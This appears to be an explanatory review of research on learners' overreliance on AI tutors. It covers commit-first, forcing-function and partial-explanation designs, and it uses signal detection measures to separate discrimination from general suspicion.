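# Tutoring designs that train learners to criticise AI arguments instead of accepting them

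## Overreliance on an AI tutor and how it is measured

An AI tutor is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that explains material to a learner, answers questions and comments on the learner's work. Much of its output is argument, meaning a conclusion supported by reasons. Some of these arguments are flawed, and the flawed ones can read as smoothly as the sound ones. *Overreliance* means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Designers have tried several ways to help learners tell sound arguments from flawed ones, such as withholding the AI's view until the learner has written down an answer, or having the AI argue the other side. Whether any of these methods works depends a good deal on how researchers define and measure success.

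### A wrong answer with a good explanation

Suppose a learner asks an AI tutor to solve this puzzle. A notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much does the pen cost? The tutor replies that the notebook accounts for $2 of the total, which leaves 20 cents for the pen. The reply is short and orderly, but it is wrong. If the pen cost 20 cents, the notebook would cost $2.20 and the pair would cost $2.40. The right answer is 10 cents. The tutor treated "costs $2 more" as "costs $2", and a learner who reads the reply without doing the sum misses the error, enters 20 cents and moves on.

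In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 participants in a university laboratory seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each invite a quick wrong answer. One group of 121 worked alone. The other 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) inside the survey as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short rationale in both cases.

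Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the items. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while the AI group got 71.0% right on items where the chatbot was correct and 31.5% on items where it was wrong. The AI group was also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for people working alone. People who had encountered more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

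Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an outside system's answer with little or no scrutiny instead of constructing one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone gives a tool, such as a calculator, a bounded task and keeps reasoning with the result. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, when participants consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they adopted its answer on 73.2% of trials, overrode it and solved the puzzle on 19.7%, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%.

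The theory behind these numbers is disputed. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this proposal faces significant challenges as it stands and defends a rival framework. The acceptance rates do not depend on which framework is right, but they are not enough to establish "surrender", because they don't distinguish a participant who read the rationale, thought it over and found it convincing from one who never read it.

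The experiment also made the chatbot wrong about half the time, far more often than a tutor in ordinary use. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) checked a language model's feedback to 70 students on a statistics mock exam and found errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of feedback, or 7%, even though the instructors had given the model the correct answers. Only 13 of the 38 exam tasks were free of errors. Some of the errors could give students a misconception without their noticing. Rare errors are in one way harder for a learner to handle, because a bad explanation may come after six weeks of good ones.

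### Help today and training for later

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system wants correct diagnoses. If doctors do better with the system than alone, it has succeeded, whether or not they learn anything from it. A teacher, by contrast, wants students to be able to spot a bad step in a different argument a month later, without help. A tool can improve performance while it is in use and still teach poorly. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which repeatedly deferring to the AI made physicians perform worse without it.

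Helping people with an immediate decision and training them require different tests. To measure help with the decision, researchers look at the answers people give while the AI is on the screen. To measure training, they need an *unaided test*, which the learner takes on new cases after the AI tutor has been removed. When the skill is judging AI arguments, the new cases may be texts that an AI wrote, but the learner judges them without the tutor's hints, questions and enforced pauses.

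Most of what is known about overreliance comes from research on people making decisions with AI help, as in a hospital, rather than on people learning. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI in the right cases. Most scored each interaction separately, and few followed how a person's reliance changes over time. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices or crowd workers. If a design lowers overreliance in such an experiment, that shows it works while it is in use, but not whether the benefit lasts after it is removed.

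### Why showing the reasons is often not enough

Showing people how an AI reached its answer, which computer scientists call explainable AI, does not by itself prevent overreliance. It is meant to help people find bad steps in the reasoning, but they can miss a bad step even when it is there to read, as in the pen puzzle.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people avoid the effort of examining each AI explanation on its merits where they can, although designers assume they will do it. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis. The mere presence of an explanation makes the AI seem more competent, so explaining a wrong answer can raise trust as much as explaining a right one.

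This account draws on the two-process theory of thinking, which distinguishes System 1, which is fast, automatic and works by association and habit, from System 2, which is slow, deliberate and follows rules. People make most daily decisions with System 1 and mostly get them right. They use System 2 when two cues conflict or they feel unsure. In the pen puzzle, "20 cents" springs to mind at once. The tutor's rationale then supports that answer, so the learner never feels the small doubt that might have prompted them to do the subtraction.

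*Need for Cognition* is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thought. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored high on it consulted the chatbot less and did better on the items where it was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, though, they were not reliably less likely than low scorers to follow a wrong answer. That difference appeared only in the pooled data from all three experiments.

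*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found no clear pattern of AI explanations making people better at telling right advice from wrong. It reanalysed earlier experiments, including 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice, with more than 50,000 decisions on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report mixed results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one experiment, they gave 27 students visual pattern puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. The students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence stayed level when the answer appeared and rose when the explanation did, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

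The same team then had 80 students each answer ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions ask the reader to analyse a short argument. The students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six correct and four incorrect, with one of four kinds of support.

| What the student saw | Agreed with correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
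| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| AI answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations helped a great deal. Students agreed more often with its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so it is false that explanations never help. One plausible cause is that the problems and explanations were both in words, so students could check an explanation directly against the argument it described. That is much harder when the problem is a pattern of shapes. Another is that the researchers prompted the model to comment on every answer option, so students read about the alternatives as well as a defence of the AI's pick. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the task, model and style of explanation all changed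 between the two studies, and each group had only 20 students. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The LSAT result is more relevant to tutoring, where the material is verbal. It suggests that good reasons can help someone who checks them, but nothing in an explanation makes the learner check.

### From the diagnostic time-out to the chat window

Even before AI, doctors sometimes reached a wrong diagnosis despite having all the knowledge they needed for the right one, because they stopped at the first idea that fitted well enough. Buçinca and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy. *Educational strategies* use courses and simulations to teach clinicians about the errors their own thinking is prone to, in the hope of improving later decisions. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step built into the task at the moment of decision, which interrupts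 quick acceptance and requires the person to think before going on. Examples include a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a set pause to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis), and a rule that the doctor must explicitly exclude an alternative.

Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than educational strategies did. They adapted the idea to AI interfaces, replacing checklist items with a button, a delay or an empty box that the user had to fill in before the AI's suggestion appeared. In their experiment, these steps reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

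Medical evidence that any of these strategies works in practice is limited, according to the *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. One trial found that guided reflection had no effect on medical students' diagnostic accuracy (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, citing reviews in which prompting people to reflect did best among the interventions compared.

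The disagreement is partly about whether errors come from haste and bias, which slowing down should reduce, or from missing knowledge. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a field still divided between the two explanations. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the two causes about equal weight and finds that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent benefits. In tutoring, a forced pause gives learners time to use what they know, but thirty more seconds with an argument that ignores confounding won't help a student who has never heard of it.

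Forcing functions also differ from tutors in purpose, since they are by definition meant for the decision at hand, while a tutor aims to educate. Using a forcing function in a tutor assumes that learners who are repeatedly made to stop and check will later do so unprompted.

Four families of design make some version of that bet:

- In a *commit-first design*, the learner records an answer or a critique before the AI's view appears.
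- A design built on the *learner-generated objection* has the learner, and not the AI, produce a reason against an argument or suggestion.
- *Socratic tutoring* is dialogue in which the tutor withholds the answer and asks questions that lead learners to examine or correct their own reasoning.
- With an *AI-presented counterargument*, the AI writes an objection or an opposing case and shows it to the learner.

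These tutoring designs differ in whether the learner or the AI criticises the argument. Learners who have to write an objection cannot finish the task without some thought, however poor, but those who read an AI's objection can accept it as passively as the argument it attacks.

### Rates of acceptance

To test whether a design works, researchers label items as sound or flawed, show the learner a mixture of both, and record which ones the learner accepts. Overreliance is the share of flawed items that the learner accepts, and underreliance is the share of sound items that the learner rejects. If the items are arguments, the label should describe the reasoning, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A learner who accepts a bad argument because its conclusion is familiar has still overrelied.

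Neither the overreliance rate nor the underreliance rate means much alone, because a learner who rejects everything has an overreliance of zero. Yet of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Teachers care about *discrimination*, which is how well a learner's acceptance tracks the quality of what the AI offers, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject.

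Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates the two. Imagine that each argument leaves the learner with some feeling of how sound it is. Sound arguments produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two ranges overlap. The learner sets a threshold and accepts whatever lies above it. Let *H* be the acceptance rate for sound items and *F* the acceptance rate for flawed ones, so that *F* is overreliance and 1 − *H* is underreliance. Then

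d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average feelings that sound and flawed arguments produce. A learner with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two apart. The second measure, *c*, is the position of the threshold, which is negative for a learner who leans towards accepting arguments and positive for one who leans towards rejecting them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard separating these two quantities as the theory's main contribution to psychology.

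Suppose a learner accepts 90% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones before a course on the dangers of AI. After the course, the learner accepts 62% of sound arguments and 23% of flawed ones.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.282 | 0.253 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.305 | −0.739 | 1.04 | +0.22 |

Overreliance has fallen from 60% to 23%, but the learner's ability to tell good arguments from bad has not changed. The learner has become more suspicious of everything and now rejects 38% of the good arguments, up from 10%, which a report of overreliance alone would not show.

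Simpler scores would not have shown this. Subtracting *F* from *H* gives 30 points before the course and 39 after it, an apparent gain. Percent correct has a further weakness, because it depends on how many flawed items the researcher includes. If half the arguments are flawed, as in the laboratory, the learner's accuracy rises from 65% to about 70%. If only 7% are flawed, as in the classroom statistics feedback, the same change in the learner lowers accuracy from about 87% to 63%.

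The formulas assume that both sets of feelings follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread particularly suspect. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the threshold. Researchers cannot detect this from plain accept-or-reject answers. Learners would have to rate each argument on a scale, say from "certainly flawed" to "certainly sound", which allows researchers to compute discrimination over all possible thresholds. Another problem is that a learner who accepts every sound argument has an *H* of 1, for which *z* is infinite, and this will happen often with ten arguments per person.

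In the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, roughly half of the 450 online participants received a small payment for each correct answer and learned after every item whether they had been right. The others received neither. In the unpaid group, people who consulted the chatbot followed 87.6% of its correct answers and 80.0% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3 and a *c* of −1.0. With payment and feedback, the rates were 92.2% and 57.7%, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a *c* of −0.8. These values are rough because they are calculated from group averages, but nearly all of the change is in discrimination rather than general wariness. People followed good answers slightly more often and bad ones much less often. The experiment did not separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and because the chatbot was present throughout, it did not show whether participants learned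 anything they could use without it.

Berger and colleagues apply the same two measures to advice-taking, but count only the cases in which the person's own judgement went against the AI's. Across ten datasets, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice about 20% of the time. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.4, as poor as in the unpaid group, but a *c* of about +0.6, which means they tended to reject advice, whereas the chatbot users tended to accept it. The tasks differed in many ways, so this contrast proves little by itself, but it fits the idea that people treat advice differently once they have a view of their own to defend. It is also a reason not to compare acceptance rates from studies that count different cases.

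### Effort, satisfaction and the comparison group

All four designs require more of the learner than reading an answer does, so studies also try to measure this added burden. Time is the easiest part to record but also the easiest to misread, because a timer that delays the AI's answer by half a minute adds half a minute whether or not the learner spends it thinking.

Researchers measure perceived effort with rating scales. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Many studies use a single question instead. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants rated on a five-point scale how mentally demanding it was to understand the AI's decisions. Researchers measure satisfaction with similar ratings of trust, preference,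 usefulness or clarity.

Such ratings are a fair measure of whether learners will put up with a design and an unreliable measure of whether it works. In the 2020 study, people caught more of the AI's errors when it explained itself by showing similar examples, but they preferred and trusted the explanations that listed general rules. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, however, the explanations that students rated highest were also the ones that helped them most. A researcher who has only the ratings therefore cannot tell whether they match the results.

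The measures so far also assume a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants in the AI group gave wrong answers 68.5% of the time on items where the chatbot was wrong. People working alone got 54.2% wrong on the same puzzles, so the difference, about 14 points, is a better estimate of the harm. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the general point that researchers need to measure how people perform before and after the AI's help to separate real reliance from mistakes they would have made anyway. The LSAT experiment shows that explanations beat bare answers, but it had no group working alone, so it cannot show how much the AI helped or hurt overall.

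One way to measure overreliance is to ask each participant for a first answer, show them the AI's, and then let them change theirs. The researcher can then count how often people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to a correct one. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review work this way. In tutoring research, however, asking for a first answer is itself a commit-first design, so the measurement exposes every group to one of the treatments under study. Using a separate group that works without AI avoids this but requires more participants.

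An evaluation of a training design must also compare it with what learners would otherwise have done with the time. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. Some students used an unrestricted chatbot, and their learning suffered. Others used a version with guardrails that gave hints, and they avoided this loss. However, they learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and their notes, which a comparison between the two chatbots alone would not have shown.

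## Making the learner commit before seeing the AI's view

Having learners commit to an answer before they see the AI's gives them something to compare it with, but how much that helps depends on what they already know. Suppose the learner with the notebook and pen had to write down a price before the tutor replied. A learner who had worked out 10 cents would have a reason to look for a mistake when the tutor answered 20. One who had also guessed 20 cents would probably feel surer of it after the tutor agreed.

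### Four ways to hold back the AI's view

In the strictest version, used in most reliance experiments, the learner answers first and may revise after seeing the AI's view. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design under the name "update", expecting people to read the explanation out of curiosity about why the AI disagreed with them. Answering first also guards against *anchoring*, the tendency for the first number or opinion people see to influence their later judgement. For example, someone who reads "20 cents" before doing any arithmetic starts from that figure.

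A milder version delays the AI's suggestion. In the same experiment, some participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The researchers assumed that people would form a guess while they waited and then check the explanation against it.

Designers can also hide the AI's view until the learner clicks a button to see it. Unsolicited advice that contradicts a person's own idea can provoke *reactance*, a resistance to being told what to do. Someone who has asked for an explanation may be more inclined to read it. Buçinca and colleagues considered this design a light form of forcing.

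Finally, the AI can show only part of its answer. It might give its reasoning but stop before the conclusion, or suggest a conclusion but leave gaps in the explanation. For the pen puzzle, a tutor could point out that the two prices add up to $2.20 and differ by $2, and leave the rest to the learner. This is meant to make people work through the reasoning to get the answer.

Only the answer-first version is fully a commit-first design, because it is the only one in which the learner records anything. The other three leave room for a first view but don't require one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that forcing designs in general explain only the AI's own choice, a weakness all four versions share. A learner who committed to option B and then reads the case for option A learns nothing about what was wrong with B. Contrastive explanations try to fill this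 gap by comparing the two options.

Some people work on a problem first without being told to. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who worked on three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Participants who adopted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start. Those who adopted many often skipped that step and pasted in whole blocks of the chatbot's text. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to avoid the errors, so this correlation doesn't show that making a careless person start with the task would help.

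### Committing to a critique

An argument already states its conclusion, so the learner commits to a judgement of the argument rather than to an answer, as they would with a puzzle. For example, an argument might claim that building libraries would reduce crime because towns with more libraries have less crime. A learner could record a verdict (sound or flawed) and name the weakest step, perhaps noting that richer towns may have both more libraries and less crime. Only then would the tutor show its own assessment, and the learner could revise. Researchers could use the verdicts to calculate the acceptance rates they need, and the critiques to check whether learners who rejected the argument did so for a good reason.

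If the AI wrote the argument, the learner has already seen its view before criticising it, so the tutor can hold back only what comes next, such as its verdict on the argument or the work it bases on that argument. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 214 people doing writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

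The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises worked no better than answering those questions alone. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so again their ratings did not match the results. The success of the assumption questions is encouraging for a tutor that teaches argument, because looking for unstated assumptions is a large part of criticising an argument.

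### The meal experiment

Most later work builds on Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment with 199 online workers. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a menu of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another menu of about ten. Someone guessing at random would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

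The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it imitated a failure of vision by overlooking the main source of carbohydrates and recommending a replacement for the next largest source, which was always a low-carbohydrate ingredient. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, along with four replacements and figures for carbohydrates saved and similarity of flavour. Participants could have caught these errors by comparing the listed ingredients with the photograph.

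Two conditions showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Three conditions used forcing designs (update, wait and the button), and one had no AI. Each participant worked through 13 meals in each of two conditions, with three AI errors in each set. For the main comparison, the researchers pooled the two immediate conditions into one group and the three forcing conditions into another.

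| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct choices. The rate of other mistakes hardly changed (27% and 26%), so most of the people whom forcing stopped from following the AI found the right ingredient. Even with forcing, people did much worse than those with no AI, who got 49% right on the same meals. When both choices in the decision were counted, the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant, although correct decisions did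 rise.

Overall accuracy was the same under forcing as under plain explanations, even though forcing helped a lot on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. Calculating backwards from the published averages suggests that, when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient on about 72% of meals with plain explanations and about 67% with a forcing design. In signal detection theory, that gives a d′ of roughly 0.2 for plain explanations and 0.5 for forcing, while *c* moves from about −0.5 to −0.2. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that forcing made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and also somewhat warier of all suggestions.

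The experiment does not show that committing first works better than the other two forcing designs, one of which was a 30-second wait. The three designs did not differ significantly on any measure. The researchers also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits, about a fifth, for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. That is reasonable in an online experiment, but a teacher cannot exclude inattentive students.

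The 2021 experiment also had no condition that asked participants why the AI might be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues say the experiment showed that asking this question reduces overreliance, but participants only answered first, waited or pressed a button. The experiment therefore does not support designs that require learners to produce objections, which is a more demanding task and needs separate evidence.

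### How much people disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings, on five-point scales, differ much less than this suggests. Other researchers often repeat the conclusion as a general law that effective forcing functions are unpopular.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
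|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The only statistically significant difference between plain explanations and forcing was in complexity. Participants did not find the task any harder with forcing, and they preferred both kinds of AI help to none.

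The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder did better at picking the right ingredient on those meals. Demanding designs that put people off would produce this pattern, but so would participants noticing the AI's errors. Someone who notices that the AI has overlooked the rice will answer correctly and trust the AI less, whichever design they are using. A teacher might welcome a loss of trust that came from catching errors.

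### Who benefited

The researchers also worried that forcing might most help the people who needed it least. They measured Need for Cognition with four questions and split participants at the median score. Overall, high scorers found the right ingredient for 67% of meals, compared with 44% for low scorers.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct ingredient choices by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The groups differed on the full decision, where high scorers improved from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' change from 3% to 6% was not significant. Overreliance on the ingredient choice fell significantly among high scorers, from 77% to 57%, but the drop among low scorers, from 50% to 37%, was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy thinking. But they tested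 each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ.

Surprisingly, with plain explanations, people who like effortful thinking followed the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who don't. But the second group was no better at finding the right ingredient, because they made other mistakes more than twice as often.

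Unexpectedly, high scorers trusted the forcing designs less than plain explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them (3.44 against 3.75), while low scorers rated the two about equally. The researchers suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might tolerate, and benefit from, stricter steps than those tested. A school could try this more easily than a hospital, because students expect to do exercises they didn't choose.

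### Advice on request

When a button reveals the AI's view, people decide for themselves when to press it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 80 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. Its verdict appeared with the photographs on some trials, while on others participants had to press a key to see it, which they did about 27% of the time.

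Overall accuracy did not differ between showing the AI's verdict automatically and showing it only on request. Participants agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its verdict than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, and so had little basis for disputing the answer. On pairs where the AI was wrong, participants did best when they had not asked.

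In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but could request a rating of how similar the faces were. People who asked for the rating then agreed with the AI less, even when it was right, so the requests seem to have come mostly from sceptics. Both results suggest that a request button reveals doubts people already have more than it creates new ones, so a learner who has misunderstood the lesson but feels confident has no reason to press it.

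### Showing part of the answer

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested explanations with parts left out. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network; in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

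The benefit again varied with Need for Cognition. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) recounts that it also depended on difficulty. Participants engaged with the partial explanation when they felt able to reason the problem out themselves, and otherwise relied on the suggestion. A tutor therefore has to leave a gap small enough for the learner to fill, and the right size will differ between a beginner and a third-year student.

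In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested advice that withheld its conclusion. They asked 400 online workers to answer two hard LSAT questions and estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. Everyone answered, saw advice from a language model, then answered again. One group received ordinary advice. Another received an "implicit answer", which argued for an LSAT option without naming it or gave all but the last step of a jar calculation. A third group saw a constant reminder to verify the advice, and a fourth saw the words with the highest model uncertainty highlighted in red or pink.

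The table includes only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Advice counts as good if it would have improved that answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Form of advice | LSAT: followed good advice | LSAT: followed bad advice | LSAT: d′ | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: d′ |
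|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | 91% | 85% | 0.3 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 67% | 57% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | 91% | 78% | 0.6 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 93% | 77% | 0.7 |

On the LSAT questions, the implicit answer cut overreliance by a third. People also used good advice less, but that drop was small enough to be chance. On the jars, it reduced the use of good and bad advice about equally, and people were no better at telling one from the other. Bo and colleagues suspect that many participants did not think the final sum was worth doing. Participants given an implicit answer also spent considerably longer on the advice, nearly twice as long on the jars relative to the time they took over their first estimate, and found it less helpful than the control group did.

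A one-sentence reminder did better than this on the LSAT questions and took almost no extra time. It was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. Its advantage on the jar task was not significant. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

The row for ordinary advice may matter most for commit-first designs. These people had already committed to an answer, but they still followed wrong advice that contradicted it 56% of the time. This shows that recording an answer first is weak protection when the learner has little confidence in it. Only 36% of first answers to the LSAT questions were right, where guessing would give 20%. Because every group answered first, the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without that step. The payment scheme may also have increased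 switching, because participants could earn a bonus on both attempts and so had some reason to hedge by giving two different answers.

People's confidence was also an unreliable sign of whether they had made the right decision about the advice. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after a wrong decision than after a right one.

### A trial in a psychotherapy course

Most of this research uses online workers who encounter the task only in the study. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on 25 graduate students over five weeks of a psychotherapy course. The tool, CARE, let students talk aloud with simulated patients and review the conversation afterwards.

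In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise each participant repeatedly. Here the software randomly chose one of four review activities at the end of every practice session, with a median of seven draws per student. The activities differed in whether students saw feedback from a language model and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

Combining AI feedback with reflection on particular remarks comes closest to making the learner commit first. The student's remark to the patient served as the first answer. The tool then showed an AI-written alternative beside it and asked how the two differed, whether the patient would have reacted differently, and what the student would say now.

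Students rated the value of sessions that ended this way at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for sessions that ended with general reflection and no feedback. Neither half of the combination reliably affected the rating on its own. Of the 17 revisions the researchers examined, students blended their own wording with the AI's in 10, copied the AI's version in 5 and kept their original words in 2. When students reflected on their remarks without seeing an alternative, they changed 5 out of 10.

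Louie and colleagues take the blending as a sign that students were thinking critically about the AI's suggestions. They may be right, but nobody had labelled the suggestions as good or bad, so the trial did not measure overreliance. A student who blends in a poor suggestion has still accepted part of it. Students also rated whether the practice was valuable and gave useful insights, but those ratings do not measure whether they became better judges.

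In the session after the combined activity, students asked fewer questions that an automatic classifier counted as strong. This was the only sign of a change in skill. The researchers suggest that students were trying out other techniques, which is possible, but the result doesn't support the idea that the activity improved their practice.

Other problems limit the comparison. A software fault hid the prompt to reflect on the whole session 48% of the times it should have appeared. Even when the activity was about particular remarks, students completed it only 16 times out of 88. Students will mostly skip an optional commit-first step, at least at the end of a long practice session.

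The students' comments at the end of the course help explain this. Of the 15 who said they had reflected on their remarks without AI feedback, 7 (47%) wanted to choose which remarks to reflect on, and 10 wanted to know why the tool had picked the ones it did. The tool had picked them using scores from its hidden feedback system. Of the 10 who said they had used the combined activity, 6 liked being able to engage critically with the AI's feedback instead of having to treat it as the gold standard.

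### Anchoring on one's own first answer

Answering first protects learners from anchoring on the AI's view, but they may anchor on their own instead. A learner who has written "sound" next to an argument may read the tutor's criticism looking for reasons to dismiss it. This is a serious possibility, because in the advice-taking data described earlier, people adopted only about a third of correct advice that contradicted them.

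In the last experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people first judged each pair of faces alone, then saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. They changed their answer in 43.6% of those disagreements. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 59% of the AI's correct objections and about 16% of its wrong ones. They therefore distinguished correct objections from wrong ones fairly well, but still rejected about four in ten of the correct ones.

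People who rejected good advice after answering first were not necessarily anchored to their answers. They might have rejected the same advice if they had seen it at the start, because those pairs were hard, with different people who looked alike or the same person looking different. A fairer test compares them with participants who saw the AI's verdict alongside the photographs. Those participants rejected about 6% of all the AI's correct verdicts, compared with about 4% when people answered first. On this evidence, committing first did not make people more likely to reject correct advice overall.

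When the AI was wrong, people who answered first ended up agreeing with about 38% of its verdicts, compared with about 28% for those who saw the verdict from the start. Most of that 38% came from participants who had made the same mistake as the AI. They saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with their answer, so nothing prompted them to look again. A tutor that always shows its view would not solve this, because the learner who wrote 20 cents for the pen would then read an argument that 20 cents is right.

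## Having the learner write objections and reasons

When the learner and the tutor have both settled on 20 cents for the pen, the tutor can still ask the learner why that price might be wrong. A learner who takes the question seriously will probably check the sum and find the mistake.

Some designs require learners to object to every argument, even sound ones. Others require only a reason for accepting or rejecting it. Much of the older psychology research concerns objections, while the best experiment with AI suggestions had participants give reasons for or against them.

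### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in judgement all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence on social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

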